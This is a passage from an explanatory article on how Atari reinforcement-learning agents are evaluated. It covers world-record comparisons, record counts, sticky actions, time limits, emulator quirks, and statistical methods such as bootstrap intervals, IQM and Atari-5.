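| Montezuma's Revenge | 197% | 0.8% |
| Pong | 117% | 99% |
| Skiing | 101% | 93% |

By human-normalised score, Agent57 beats the reference player by its smallest margin in Skiing, and its score in Asteroids is three times as high. Measured against human world records, Agent57 is close to the record in Skiing but far below it in Asteroids. The results differ because the reference player was already near the record in Skiing but scored less than half a percent of the record in Asteroids.

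### Counting broken records

Danijar Hafner and colleagues also used the records in 2020 to score DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. They capped each game's score at 100% of the record before averaging, and DreamerV2 reached 28%. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper on DreamerV3, still describes DreamerV2 as having surpassed human performance on Atari.

Jiajun Fan, whose review of Atari research has come up already, made the number of broken records a headline result. Fan, Xiao and Huang (2021), in *GDI*, reported 22 after 200 million frames, and the 2022 version of the work repeats the number. GDI (generalized data distribution iteration) aims to learn more from limited play by controlling how the agent behaves while it gathers experience. The agent picks its actions with the probabilities

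π = ε · softmax(A₁/τ₁) + (1 − ε) · softmax(A₂/τ₂).

Here A₁ and A₂ are two estimates of how much better each action is than the average action, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The temperatures τ₁ and τ₂ set how random the choice of action is, and ε sets the balance between the two estimates. A controller learns which combinations of these three numbers lead to high scores, much as Agent57's controller chooses among its 32 policies. When Fan and Xiao removed the controller from a simpler version of the agent, its performance fell sharply.

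They compare their strongest version, GDI-H³, with earlier agents on 57 games:

| Agent | Human-normalised median | Record-normalised median | Record-normalised mean | Same mean, each game capped at 200% | Records beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 231% | 5% | 28% | 28% | 4 |
| R2D2 | 1,342% | 34% | 99% | 60% | 15 |
| Agent57 | 1,933% | 44% | 126% | 76% | 18 |
| GDI-H³ | 1,146% | 51% | 154% | 71% | 22 |

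Agent57 leads on the usual median and the capped mean, and GDI-H³ leads on the other three measures. A few very high scores inflate GDI-H³'s mean. Its score on James Bond, nearly 14 times the record, alone adds 24 points to that mean.

Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Learnable Behavior Control*, raised the count to 24 with an agent called LBC, which mixes three learned policies and trains for a billion frames. Fan is the first author of all these papers, so the highest counts come from one line of work with one way of counting. That way is generous. Fan counts a record as broken if the agent's score equals it, while SABER requires the agent to exceed it. The per-game scores show how much this matters for LBC:

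- In four of the 24 games (Boxing, Breakout, Chopper Command and Pong), LBC only equals the record.
- In Double Dunk and Tennis, LBC beats records that Toromanoff and colleagues could not find on Twin Galaxies.
- In Enduro, the record was a distance, which they had to convert into points.

That leaves 17 games in which LBC's average is higher than the points record on SABER's list. One of them is Seaquest, where LBC has 1,000,000 points and the record is 999,999. In Asterix, LBC has 999,999 points and the record is 1,000,000, so this game counts as a failure. These one-point differences don't show that LBC plays Seaquest better than people and Asterix worse.

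Score counters also distort some comparisons. Toromanoff and colleagues found that in Asterix, Defender and Video Pinball, the emulator subtracts a million points when the score reaches a million. Unless researchers correct for the reset, an agent that plays almost perfectly can finish with any score below a million. LBC scored exactly 999,999 in Video Pinball, where the record is 89 million. The counter is the most likely explanation, so the comparison is a poor measure of the agent's skill.

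Counting records also favours a different kind of agent than the usual human reference does. LBC equals or beats the most records but scores below the human reference in six games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Skiing, Solaris and Surround. Agent57 equals or beats fewer records but never scores below the human reference. Agent57 and MEME beat the record in Frostbite, where LBC reaches 3% of it, and MEME beats the record in Bank Heist, where LBC reaches less than 2%. With these two games added to LBC's 24, some agent has matched or beaten the listed record in at least 26 games.

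### Montezuma's Revenge and knowledge of the game

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple, collecting keys and avoiding traps. Random play scores zero, the human reference is 4,753 points and the human world record is 1,219,200. Go-Explore, the most successful agent on this game, has scored both above and below the record, depending on how much knowledge of the game its makers gave it.

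Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It picks a promising one, returns to it and explores from there, so it doesn't have to rediscover the way each time. It can return efficiently by saving and restoring the emulator's state, as Naddaf's search agents did. It then trains a network to imitate the best routes it has found, adding some randomness so that the network can cope when play departs slightly from those routes.

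The archive needs a rule for deciding which screens count as the same place. In the general version, the rule compares shrunken, simplified images. In the other version, it uses knowledge of the game supplied by the researchers, such as the character's position, the room and the keys the character holds. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues reported results for both versions in *Nature* in 2021.

| Agent | Score | Human-normalised | Record-normalised |
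|---|---|---|---|
| LBC | 2,500 | 53% | 0.2% |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | 197% | 0.8% |
| MEME | 12,437 | 262% | 1.0% |
| Go-Explore, without game knowledge | 43,791 | 921% | 3.6% |
| Go-Explore, with game knowledge | about 1.7 million | about 36,000% | about 140% |

The comparison table in *Learnable Behavior Control* lists a lower Go-Explore score of 24,758, which is 2% of the record. With either score, the version without game knowledge is far above the usual human reference but far below the best human play.

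With game knowledge, Go-Explore's average beats the record by a clear margin. The score is superhuman by the definition Toromanoff and colleagues propose, but it does not show that a general learning program is superhuman at the game, because the researchers had told the program which features of the screen mattered. Human players also know what a key is before they start, so this help is not obviously unfair in a comparison with people. It is a problem, however, for a benchmark meant to test one method on many games without special preparation for each.

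### A record is one person's best game

An agent's score in these comparisons is usually an average over many episodes, while a record is the highest score anyone has submitted, perhaps after years of attempts. Even a player as good as the record holder would usually score below the record.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a player is equally likely to lose at any moment and collects points at a steady rate. The final scores then follow an exponential distribution. If the average is μ, the expected best score in n games is

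μ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

After 1,000 games, the player's best score would be about 7.5 times their average. An equally able agent would therefore average about 13% of the player's record, which SABER classes as only "medium". After a million games, the best score would be about 14 times the average, and the agent would average about 7% of the record.

Under the model, a result of 10% or 20% could be compatible with expert play in games of this kind, but the difference between best and average scores does not appear large enough to explain Rainbow-IQN's median of 3%. Real scores may vary more than they do in the model, especially when a player improves during a long game or when later levels are worth more, and the difference could then be larger.

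This difference also makes it almost impossible for an agent to tie the record in games with a maximum score. A person can set the Pong record with one perfect game, but an agent has to win every point in every game to average 21. Agent57's average of 20.67 in Pong and MEME's 99.85 out of 100 in Boxing therefore count as failures, although both agents have evidently mastered these games.

Playing time also affects the comparison. People set many of the records in sessions of several hours, while the Agent57 and GDI results come from episodes of at most 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that people could not have reached those records in half an hour either. In games that good players rarely lose, the difference between an agent's score and the record therefore partly reflects the difference in playing time.

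### How reliable the records are

Players submitted the records, so their reliability depends on how well Twin Galaxies checked them. In January 2018 it banned Todd Rogers, a celebrated Atari player, and removed all his scores after a dispute over his record of 5.51 seconds in the racing game Dragster, which had stood since 1982. The case shows that a doubtful score could survive for more than three decades. It doesn't discredit any particular number on SABER's list, because Dragster is not one of the 57 games and the list dates from a year and a half after the removal.

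An inflated record makes agents look worse than they are, while a record that few people have tried to beat makes them look better. The record in Space Invaders is about 400 times as far above random play as the human reference, but in Star Gunner it is only eight times as far. The difference may come from the games themselves, or Space Invaders may have attracted far more serious players, in which case the Star Gunner record is easier for an agent to beat.

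The comparison is also uncertain because many cartridges offer several variants and difficulty levels, and a record in one variant may be impossible to reach in another. In Freeway, a timed game, Rainbow, GDI-H³, LBC and MEME all score about 34, while the listed record is 38. The agents may share a weakness, but their similar scores make it more likely that something about the game or its settings limits the score. Some records may also have been set on a real console, where play can differ from play in an emulator, particularly in games that depend on exact timing.

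Besides Enduro, SABER marks its records for Boxing, Pong and Skiing as extrapolated from a reported time or some other quantity. It has no record for Double Dunk, Elevator Action or Tennis. Fan filled the gaps for the usual 57 games, so the later counts include some records that SABER lacks.

These problems affect individual games more than the overall result. Even if several records were wrong by a factor of two, Rainbow's median would remain in single figures and Agent57 would still be far below the record in games such as Asteroids and Kangaroo. The problems matter much more for a claim that an agent has broken 22 records rather than 18.

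### What "superhuman" can mean

The same paper can use "superhuman" in two senses. Fan and Xiao write that GDI achieves superhuman performance, and also that there is "a long way to go before obtaining real superhuman agents". Each statement is reasonable for the human score it uses as a reference. But an average score above a verified record, under the same settings, supports the claim that the agent typically does better than anyone is known to have done. That is a much stronger claim than an average above the usual human reference can support.

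Toromanoff and colleagues are right that a score above the usual human reference does not establish superhuman play. The world record is a demanding test, but falling short of it does not rule out superhuman play. An agent at 60% of the record might be worse than the best players, or it might be better than any of them plays on an ordinary day.

Fan argues that a superhuman agent should also learn as efficiently as people do, and proposes a limit of 200 million training frames. Agent57 trained for roughly half a century of playing time, longer than anyone could have practised when he wrote. This is a sensible objection to calling Agent57 a superhuman learner, but a weaker objection to claims about how well the trained agent plays, since people don't judge a chess program's strength by how many games it needed for training.

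A better test for Atari would resemble the Go match between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo. They played five games under the same rules, and the result did not depend on Lee's best game ever. Researchers could invite several leading Atari players, give them the agent's settings and time limit, and compare average scores over the same number of episodes. This would avoid using either the usual reference score, which does not come from a leading player, or the world record, which is a single best score rather than an average. It would take a great deal of expert time.

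## Experiments that change the rules of the test

Replacing the human reference with a world record changes an agent's normalised score but not its raw score. The raw score depends on rules that researchers set: whether a game behaves identically every time, which actions the agent can choose, when an episode ends, and which of the agent's scores is reported. Several experiments have changed only these rules, and some of the effects are as large as the gap between successive generations of agents.

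### Playing from memory

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, so a program can repeat a game exactly by pressing every button on the same sixtieth of a second. People never play quite the same game twice because they can't time every press that precisely. In some games, a reset can leave the emulator's timers and memory in slightly different states, so the ALE contains code that makes every episode begin from the same state.

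Machado and colleagues tested an agent called the Brute that relies entirely on this repetition. It stores its past games as a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each point stands for the sequence of actions leading to it. The Brute also stores the screens, but it never has to interpret them, because in a deterministic game the actions determine what appears.

After each episode, the Brute works backwards from the end and updates the value of every action it took:

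q(h, a) = r + max q(h′, b)

Here h is the sequence so far, a is the action, r is the points it earned, h′ is the sequence after that action, and the maximum is over all possible next actions b. Untried actions count as −∞, so q is the highest total the Brute has obtained from that point on. In the next episode, the Brute usually takes the action with the highest value, but occasionally tries a random one to look for a better one. It does this less often at points it has visited many times. The Brute therefore replays the opening of a good game almost unchanged and experiments mostly later in the game.

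Machado and colleagues ran the Brute for 50 million frames, or about ten days of play, on each of the five games that the original ALE paper had set aside for tuning. In Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN with the same amount of play. In Space Invaders it scored more than twice as much as DQN. Calculated from the random and human reference scores in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, the Brute's human-normalised scores in these two games are 81% and 85%. In its 2015 paper, DeepMind counted 75% or more as human-level, so the Brute would have qualified in both games even though it ignores the screen.

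The Brute did much worse in the other three games. In Freeway it averaged about one point, while DQN averaged 32. The Brute discovers improvements by chance, and random play almost never gets the chicken across the road. But in an earlier test with different settings, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues wanted to make memorised sequences useless without making the games harder for agents that respond to what they see. Their solution, sticky actions, works frame by frame:

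1. The agent chooses an action.
2. With a probability of 75%, the emulator carries it out.
3. Otherwise, the emulator repeats whatever action it carried out on the previous frame.
4. On the next frame, the emulator draws again. Once the new action has taken effect, repeating the previous action makes no difference until the agent changes its choice.

If ς is the probability of repetition, a new action starts k frames late with probability ςᵏ(1 − ς). (The paper prints this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped.) At the usual setting of 25%, the action starts on time 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, about six milliseconds. A player watching the screen can easily correct for this, but a memorised sequence cannot. The chance that 100 changes of action all happen on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, about one in three trillion.

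The table shows the results for the Brute and DQN. The scores for random play come from *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*.

| Game | Random play | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 269 | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 414 | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
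| Seaquest | 88 | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 136 | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute does about as well as random play in all five games. DQN's score falls most in Asterix, by 11%, which is less than the standard deviation between its deterministic training runs. DQN could have memorised sequences under the old rules, but its scores do not seem to have depended on doing so.

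Sticky actions can lower other agents' scores too. Machado and colleagues also tested an older kind of learner, which adds up weighted features of the screen, and its score fell by 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. Across 60 games, however, both learners scored lower than in earlier publications only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

An earlier experiment by Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, shows that training conditions matter too. It compared two versions of an agent whose neural networks came from simulated evolution. The version evolved in deterministic games scored higher in those games than the version evolved with some randomness, but its performance collapsed under several mild forms of randomness. The other version performed much better when conditions changed.

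Go-Explore found its routes through Montezuma's Revenge in a deterministic emulator, and the paper introducing it argued that the field should have benchmarks both with and without randomness during training. Toromanoff and colleagues prefer to use the same conditions in training and testing because real tasks rarely offer a perfectly repeatable practice version. For a claim about how well the finished agent plays, randomness in testing matters more than randomness in training.

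### Other ways to add randomness

DeepMind's 2015 test used *no-op starts*, in which the agent does nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, before it begins to play. This defeats an agent that has memorised only one sequence of actions, but the rest of the game is still deterministic. There are only 31 possible delays, so an agent that can tell them apart needs at most 31 sequences. In Freeway, the delay has no effect.

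Human starts have the same weakness, since an agent can memorise a good continuation from each of 100 positions. They also change what a score means, because an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong cannot reach 21, however well it plays.

Other methods add randomness throughout the game, and the differences between them matter in Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by hopping over the edge. With *random action noise*, the emulator sometimes replaces the agent's choice with any other action, so an agent standing safely at the edge can be thrown off. With a fixed *random delay*, if the agent hops towards the edge and then lets go of the joystick, the old command continues until the delay is over, which may be long enough for another hop that takes it over the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can let go shortly before landing, and the old command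 will very probably have stopped by the time it lands.

*Random frame skips*, which OpenAI's Gym software used, make each action last for an unpredictable number of frames. The agent cannot respond to anything that happens during those frames, but its next action takes effect immediately, so it keeps the perfect reactions that sticky actions take away. In Q*bert, a perfectly timed series of moves can exploit a programming error, and changing only the starting position does not rule this out.

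DeepMind's human references predate sticky actions, so an agent tested with sticky actions has a small handicap that the human player did not have. This handicap, a delay averaging six milliseconds, is unlikely to matter much in most games. Memorisation is the greater concern, because it allows an agent to score highly without any of the skill that the comparison with people is meant to measure.

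### Lost lives and unused joystick positions

Many Atari games give the player several lives. DeepMind ended each of DQN's training episodes when the agent lost a life, but let test episodes continue until the game was over. The agent estimates how many more points it can expect, and that number is zero when an episode ends. It therefore learns to treat losing a life as being as bad as losing the game. This teaches it to be careful, but may make it too careful, since risking one life of five can be worthwhile. Later work found that the rule sometimes lowers scores. Machado and colleagues recommend against it, partly because it gives the agent game-specific information that the agent should have to work out from the screen.

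The list of actions also gives the agent information. In Phoenix, the player can only move left or right, use a shield and fire, so many joystick positions do the same thing. The ALE can reduce the 18 actions to the eight that differ. Otherwise, the agent has to discover that the other ten are duplicates. The reduced list has also changed between versions of the software, and Toromanoff and colleagues mention that this caused problems for one attempt to reproduce DeepMind's Breakout score.

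Castro changed one such setting at a time in experiments with DQN. He trained five agents for each setting and used five games that other researchers had selected because results on them predict results on the full set. The direction and size of the effect differed between games, so there is no standard correction for a published score.

### The best score or the latest one

An agent's ability rises and falls during training, so researchers also have to decide which score to report. DeepMind tested DQN at regular intervals and reported the best version's score. Machado and colleagues instead average the scores from the last 100 episodes of training, which lowers the result for an agent that learns to play well and then forgets.

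In Centipede, the average score of Machado and colleagues' feature-based learner fell from 15,600 points after 100 million frames to 1,189 after 200 million. Using the reference scores in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, that is a fall from 136% of human level to −9%. The same training runs can therefore support a claim of superhuman play or show an agent that is worse than random, depending on when the score is taken. DQN was less extreme, but its score after 200 million frames was the highest of the four recorded during training in only 35 of 60 games.

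Picking the best of many tests also rewards luck. Suppose a researcher tests an agent 100 times during training while its true ability stays the same, and the errors are normally distributed. The highest result will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high. Retesting the chosen version on new episodes removes this bias, as DeepMind did in its duelling-network paper. The researcher is still reporting a version from the agent's best point in training, however, so the other problem remains.

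Averaging scores during training has its own disadvantage, because agents take some random actions while they learn, and these can lower their scores. The average is therefore a good measure of how reliably an agent learns, but a separate test of the finished agent better measures how well it can play.

### Rainbow under stricter rules

Toromanoff and colleagues measured the combined effect of these rules. They retrained Rainbow for 200 million frames with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no signal for lost lives, and averaged its scores over 100 consecutive training episodes. They kept the original paper's 30-minute limit and compared both sets of results with human world records.

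| | Original results | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Record-normalised median | 4.20% | 2.61% |
| Record-normalised mean | 24.10% | 17.09% |
| Records beaten | 2 | 1 |

The median fell by 1.59 percentage points, or 38%. That drop is almost as large as Rainbow's lead over DQN, which is about 1.8 points when both follow the same rules. A researcher who compared a new agent under the old rules with Rainbow under the new ones could easily mistake the difference in rules for several years of progress.

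Several rules changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which one was responsible. Toromanoff and colleagues also used their own version of Rainbow and trained it only once on most games, although they had checked on some games that the code they started from matched the original. The loss is large for a comparison between agents but small compared with the margin over humans in many claims of superhuman play. An agent with a human-normalised score of 800% that lost 38% of its lead over random play would still score about 500%, while one with a score of 120% would drop to 74%.

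### Time limits

In most games, a better player survives longer, but in a few, such as Atlantis and Enduro, a competent agent can play forever. Once an agent has stopped losing, its score grows roughly in proportion to its playing time, so a 30-minute test gives about six times the score of a five-minute test even if the agent plays no better.

Toromanoff and colleagues measured the same agents' scores after five minutes, after 30 minutes and with practically no time limit. The percentages are again record-normalised.

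| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

The medians rise by about a fifth from the first row to the last, while the means rise by two thirds or more. A few endless games cause much of that difference. For Rainbow-IQN, the three games capped at 200% contribute 10 points, almost as much as the whole increase between 30 minutes and no limit.

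The effect on human-normalised scores is easy to calculate for an endless game in which random play earns almost nothing. If the agent scores v(agent) points a minute for T(agent) minutes, and the human scores v(human) points a minute for T(human) minutes, then

HNS ≈ (v(agent) / v(human)) × (T(agent) / T(human)).

An agent's human-normalised score depends on both how well and how long the agent and the human play. Suppose an agent plays Enduro at exactly the pace of DeepMind's games tester, who scored 309.6 points in up to five minutes. The agent is at 100% after five minutes and at 600% after 30 minutes, when it has 1,857.6 points. With the later human reference of 860.5 points, the two results are 36% and 216%. The later player's time limit is unknown, so a reader cannot tell how much of either result comes from skill and how much from playing time.

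A time limit can also hide differences between agents. Rainbow, Ape-X and IQN, all strong agents of the time, have almost the same reported scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball. All three keep playing until time runs out, so the small differences in their scores are weak evidence about the algorithms.

Mistakes about the time limit can produce very high scores. The 2017 paper on PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, reports 2,311,815 points in Atlantis, a human-normalised score of about 33,500%. Toromanoff and colleagues consider this almost certainly wrong, because no agent could score that much in 30 minutes. The paper on C51, one of Rainbow's components, contained the same mistake until it was corrected.

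SABER removes the time limit almost entirely. For a comparison with the usual human reference, however, giving the agent and the human the same limit matters more than having a long one.

### When the game itself misbehaves

Very long episodes also reveal faults that would not appear in a 30-minute test. Toromanoff and colleagues found that Battle Zone consistently reached a state in which nothing happened any more. Even 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point nor ended the episode. The same thing happened less often in Yars' Revenge. One such episode can ruin a training run, so SABER ends an episode after five minutes without any reward.

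In Asterix, Defender and Video Pinball, the score counter returns to zero at a million points, giving the agent a reward of about minus one million. Reward clipping turns this into −1 during training, so it has little effect on the agent, but the reported score still drops by the full million.

An agent that earns 1,050,000 points in Asterix would be credited with 50,000, or 604% of human level. A weaker agent that earns 900,000 would get 10,926%. The scores of the first Rainbow agent that Toromanoff and colleagues trained on Asterix fluctuated in this way. The researchers recommend ignoring any reward below −1,000, because no genuine reward in the 61 games was that low.

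Breakout does not start until the player presses the fire button, and some games require another press after each lost life. An agent that has not learned this can spend a long time on a motionless screen and fill its memory with useless experience. Many researchers have the software press the button automatically. Toromanoff and colleagues reasonably argue that a general agent should learn to press it, but an agent may then score poorly because it failed to start the game rather than because it played badly.

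### The rules in current software and papers

Researchers who do not choose these settings get their software's defaults. Sticky actions have been on by default, at 25%, since version 0.5.0 of the ALE, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. But the ALE's interface for running many copies of a game at once defaults to no sticky actions and up to 30 no-ops at the start, according to the foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*. Two researchers who both use the package's default settings can therefore run different tests.

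EnvPool, another program for running many games in parallel, and the Atari software described in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* both turn sticky actions off so that results are deterministic. All of these use the reduced list of actions by default, contrary to what Machado and colleagues recommended. Of the four packages that Castro checked, only Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL end a training episode by default when a life is lost. In its guide, the Farama Foundation tells researchers in capital letters that they must report any use of its lost-life signal, because it affects training so much.

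The name of a game does not specify the rules of the test either. The Farama Foundation used to list six variants of the first version of Amidar, including one that combined random frame skips with sticky actions and another that had neither. Version 0.11 of the ALE reduced the total number of registered variants from 960 to 210. The Farama Foundation kept one type because it was the most popular and another because it follows recommended practice, so the most popular settings evidently still differ from the recommended ones.

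Papers published in 2026 use different rules. Lintunen and Machado trained Wayfarer with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no information about lives beyond what is on the screen. They allowed 30 minutes per episode and averaged the scores from the last tenth of training. These settings are close to the 2017 recommendations, but because Machado co-wrote the paper, it is weak evidence that the field has adopted them. *AtariBench* is a different test, with 30-second runs and pauses for thinking.

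Even within the Wayfarer paper, the agents followed different rules. Its results for DQN, Rainbow and IQN come from DQN Zoo, a collection of agents that Google DeepMind published in 2020. Those agents had the reduced list of actions, information about lost lives, and no-op starts instead of sticky actions. Lintunen and Machado acknowledge that this may favour the older agents, so Wayfarer's true lead over them may be larger. When they averaged each agent's score over the whole of training instead of the last tenth, Rainbow and IQN changed places in the ranking.

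## Statistical re-analyses of published scores

Two training runs of the same agent, under the same rules, can end with very different scores. The agent's neural network starts from random settings and its first actions are partly random, so early chance events affect the experience it later learns from. Averaging many runs would solve the problem, but training requires a lot of computation. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five standard runs on some 50 games take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, estimate that renting the hardware to repeat Agent57's results once would cost between $31,000 and $110,000. Since DQN, most researchers have used five or fewer runs per game.

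In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs. They trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five games and scaled the results between a minimum and a maximum score for each game. Averaged over the five games, DQN's median run reached 23% of that range, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 11% and 28%. Rainbow's median was 57%, with percentiles of 49% and 63%. Even a low-scoring Rainbow run tended to beat a high-scoring DQN run. A handful of runs would therefore be enough to show which is better on these games, though many published improvements are much smaller than the gap between these two.

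### One hundred runs per game

Agarwal and colleagues studied the problem on the Atari 100k test. They chose five influential agents: DER and OTR (two versions of Rainbow adapted to short training), DrQ, CURL and SPR. The published results for these agents came from 5 to 20 runs per game, whereas Agarwal and colleagues trained each agent 100 times on each of the 26 games. Including a corrected version of DrQ and a second set of runs for DER, they completed 18,200 runs.

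They then treated the 100 runs as a stand-in for all possible runs. They drew a few runs per game at random, calculated the median human-normalised score and put the runs back, repeating this 100,000 times. The spread of these medians shows what different teams could have reported for the same agent.

Several published medians were far too high or too low, and a dependable median required about 50 to 100 runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues also compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. Using the median, it took 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. Even when they left the copy's scores unchanged, the medians of two sets of 100 runs could differ by 20%.

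Medians from few runs are also biased, because each game's average is noisy and the noise changes which games end up in the middle of the ranking. Going from 5 to 100 runs changed SPR's expected median by 0.03, more than a third of its 0.08 lead over the corrected DrQ. The size and direction of the bias depend on the agent, so researchers cannot remove it by subtracting the same amount from every agent's score.

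The re-analysis, which also covered full-length results, cast doubt on several accepted rankings:

| Comparison | Published impression | Re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| OTR and DER, Atari 100k | OTR is better | DER may be better |
| CURL and DER, Atari 100k | CURL is better | DER is better when both follow the same scoring rule |
| M-IQN and Rainbow, 200 million frames | M-IQN has the higher median | The uncertainty intervals overlap heavily |
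| C51 and DQN, 200 million frames | C51 is much better | The intervals overlap when DQN uses a newer optimiser |

CURL's apparent lead came from its scoring rule rather than from luck. The rule involved taking a maximum, which pushes results upwards. Under the same rule, DER scored far above CURL's published result.

Overlapping intervals do not prove that two agents are equally good. With 5 to 15 runs, Agarwal and colleagues could not establish that SPR beats DER, but with more runs they could. They recommend calculating an interval for the difference between the agents' scores. With five runs, for example, the interval for the corrected DrQ's lead over DER in median score ran from 0.01 to 0.21, so the improvement could be large or almost zero.

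Some researchers have proposed fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. At best, this would make everyone repeat the same random choices, and it does not reliably do even that. When Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, because graphics processors introduce their own randomness.

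### A bootstrap interval, step by step

A team that can afford only a few runs can still report how uncertain its result is. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *stratified bootstrap*, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the runs the team already has. Suppose an agent has trained three times on each of four games, with these human-normalised scores:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
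| A | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| D | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |

The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the three lowest and three highest of the 12 scores, which here means all of games A and D. The other six average 0.90. To get an interval around that number, a researcher does the following:

1. For each game separately, draw three scores at random from its three runs, returning each score before drawing the next. Game B might give 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8.
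2. Calculate the IQM of the 12 scores drawn.
3. Repeat the first two steps many thousands of times.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

The remaining results range from 0.73 to 1.07, so these runs do not show whether the agent's true IQM is above or below the human reference. The mean is 1.73, with an interval of about 1.0 to 2.7 by the same procedure. Nearly all of that width comes from game D, where one run scored 9.

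"Stratified" resampling draws scores separately within each game, so every resample contains three scores from each. Pooling the games makes the method practical. On Atari 100k, Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals for the whole set of games were reliable with about 10 runs per game, while an interval for a single game needed 20 to 30.

With three runs, the bootstrap intervals were too narrow. The three scores lie closer to their own average than to the agent's true average, and resampling can only repeat those scores. For a simple average of three runs, the bootstrap understates the standard error by about 18%.

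Readers can also mistake the interval for the range of scores an agent is likely to get. Tanaka and Mahmood point out that the interval shrinks as a team adds runs, however much the agent's scores vary. Someone who plans to train an agent only once needs to know how much individual runs vary, so Tanaka and Mahmood recommend also reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs.

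### Performance profiles

A *performance profile* shows all the runs instead of condensing them into one number. With M games and N runs per game, its height at a score τ is

F(τ) = (number of runs that score above τ) / (M × N).

In the example, 11 of the 12 runs score above 0, eight above 0.5, five above 1 and two above 3, so the curve falls from 92% to 67%, 42% and then 17%. The bootstrap resamples also give a band around the curve, from 25% to 50% at a score of 1.

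At the same score of 1, the 2013 curve of game averages would be at 50%, because the averages for games C and D are above 1. The curve would not show that one run of game C fell below 1.

If one agent's profile is higher everywhere, that agent is better at every level of performance, but in practice the curves usually cross. In the full-length results, Agarwal and colleagues found that IQN does better than Rainbow above about 200% of the human reference and worse below it. Which agent is better depends on whether a researcher wants very high scores or fewer weak ones.

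### Does the IQM hide the hardest games?

Agarwal and colleagues prefer the IQM because extreme games distort it less than they distort the mean, and because it is steadier than the median. For SPR, the expected median differed by 0.05 between 3 runs and 100, while the expected IQM differed by 0.006.

But an average that drops the lowest quarter of the scores can leave out an agent's worst failures, which matter most to a claim of general ability. MuZero, for instance, scores below the human reference in six of the 57 games, and all six fall in the lowest quarter, which contains about 14 games. If those scores rose to exactly 100%, MuZero would at least match the human reference in every game, but an IQM of the game averages would not change.

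Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the optimality gap and performance profiles alongside the IQM, and both would show the change. MuZero's optimality gap would fall from 0.12 to zero. The IQM can also reflect progress on hard games. If the agent in the four-game example scored 1.0 in every run of game A, those scores would move into the middle half and the IQM would rise from 0.90 to 1.10. But the IQM does not capture the early progress from nothing to something that researchers working on hard games care about.

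The full-length results suggest that the objection matters in practice. The ranking of agents changed when Agarwal and colleagues used optimality gap instead of IQM or median. Newer agents had typically improved on average but seemed to do worse in games where they scored below the human reference. The additional measures address the objection only if readers look at them, and an abstract usually has room for only one number.

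### Choosing other games

The stratified bootstrap keeps the list of games fixed, so it can show whether a ranking would probably survive new runs on the same games, but not whether it would hold on different games.

Castro compared DQN and Rainbow by training each agent five times per game and gave bootstrap intervals, but the ranking by IQM still changed with the selection of games, sometimes dramatically. In Tanaka and Mahmood's 100 runs, Rainbow was far ahead on their five games, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Rainbow's advantage seems to depend on the game. A paper that reports one convenient selection of games can therefore have a narrow interval and still mislead readers about which agent is generally better.

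Aitchison and colleagues collected published results for 62 agents with scores in at least 40 games, and searched for the five games that best predict an agent's median score over all 57. They found Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert, the same five that Tanaka and Mahmood used.

The prediction is a linear regression on logarithms, which keeps very high scores from dominating. First, Aitchison and colleagues convert each human-normalised score s, in per cent, into log₁₀(1 + s), counting negative scores as zero. They then add up the five results with fixed weights:

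log₁₀(1 + median) ≈ 0.382 B + 0.068 D + 0.311 N + 0.124 P + 0.081 Q

Each letter stands for the converted score in the game with that initial. The formula has no constant term, so an agent that plays at random gets a predicted median of zero.

| Games used for the prediction | Approximate error in the median |
|---|---|
| Name This Game only | 27% |
| Three of the five games | 14% |
| All five (Atari-5) | 10% |
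| Ten games (Atari-10) | 7% |
| The seven games of the first DQN paper | 39% |

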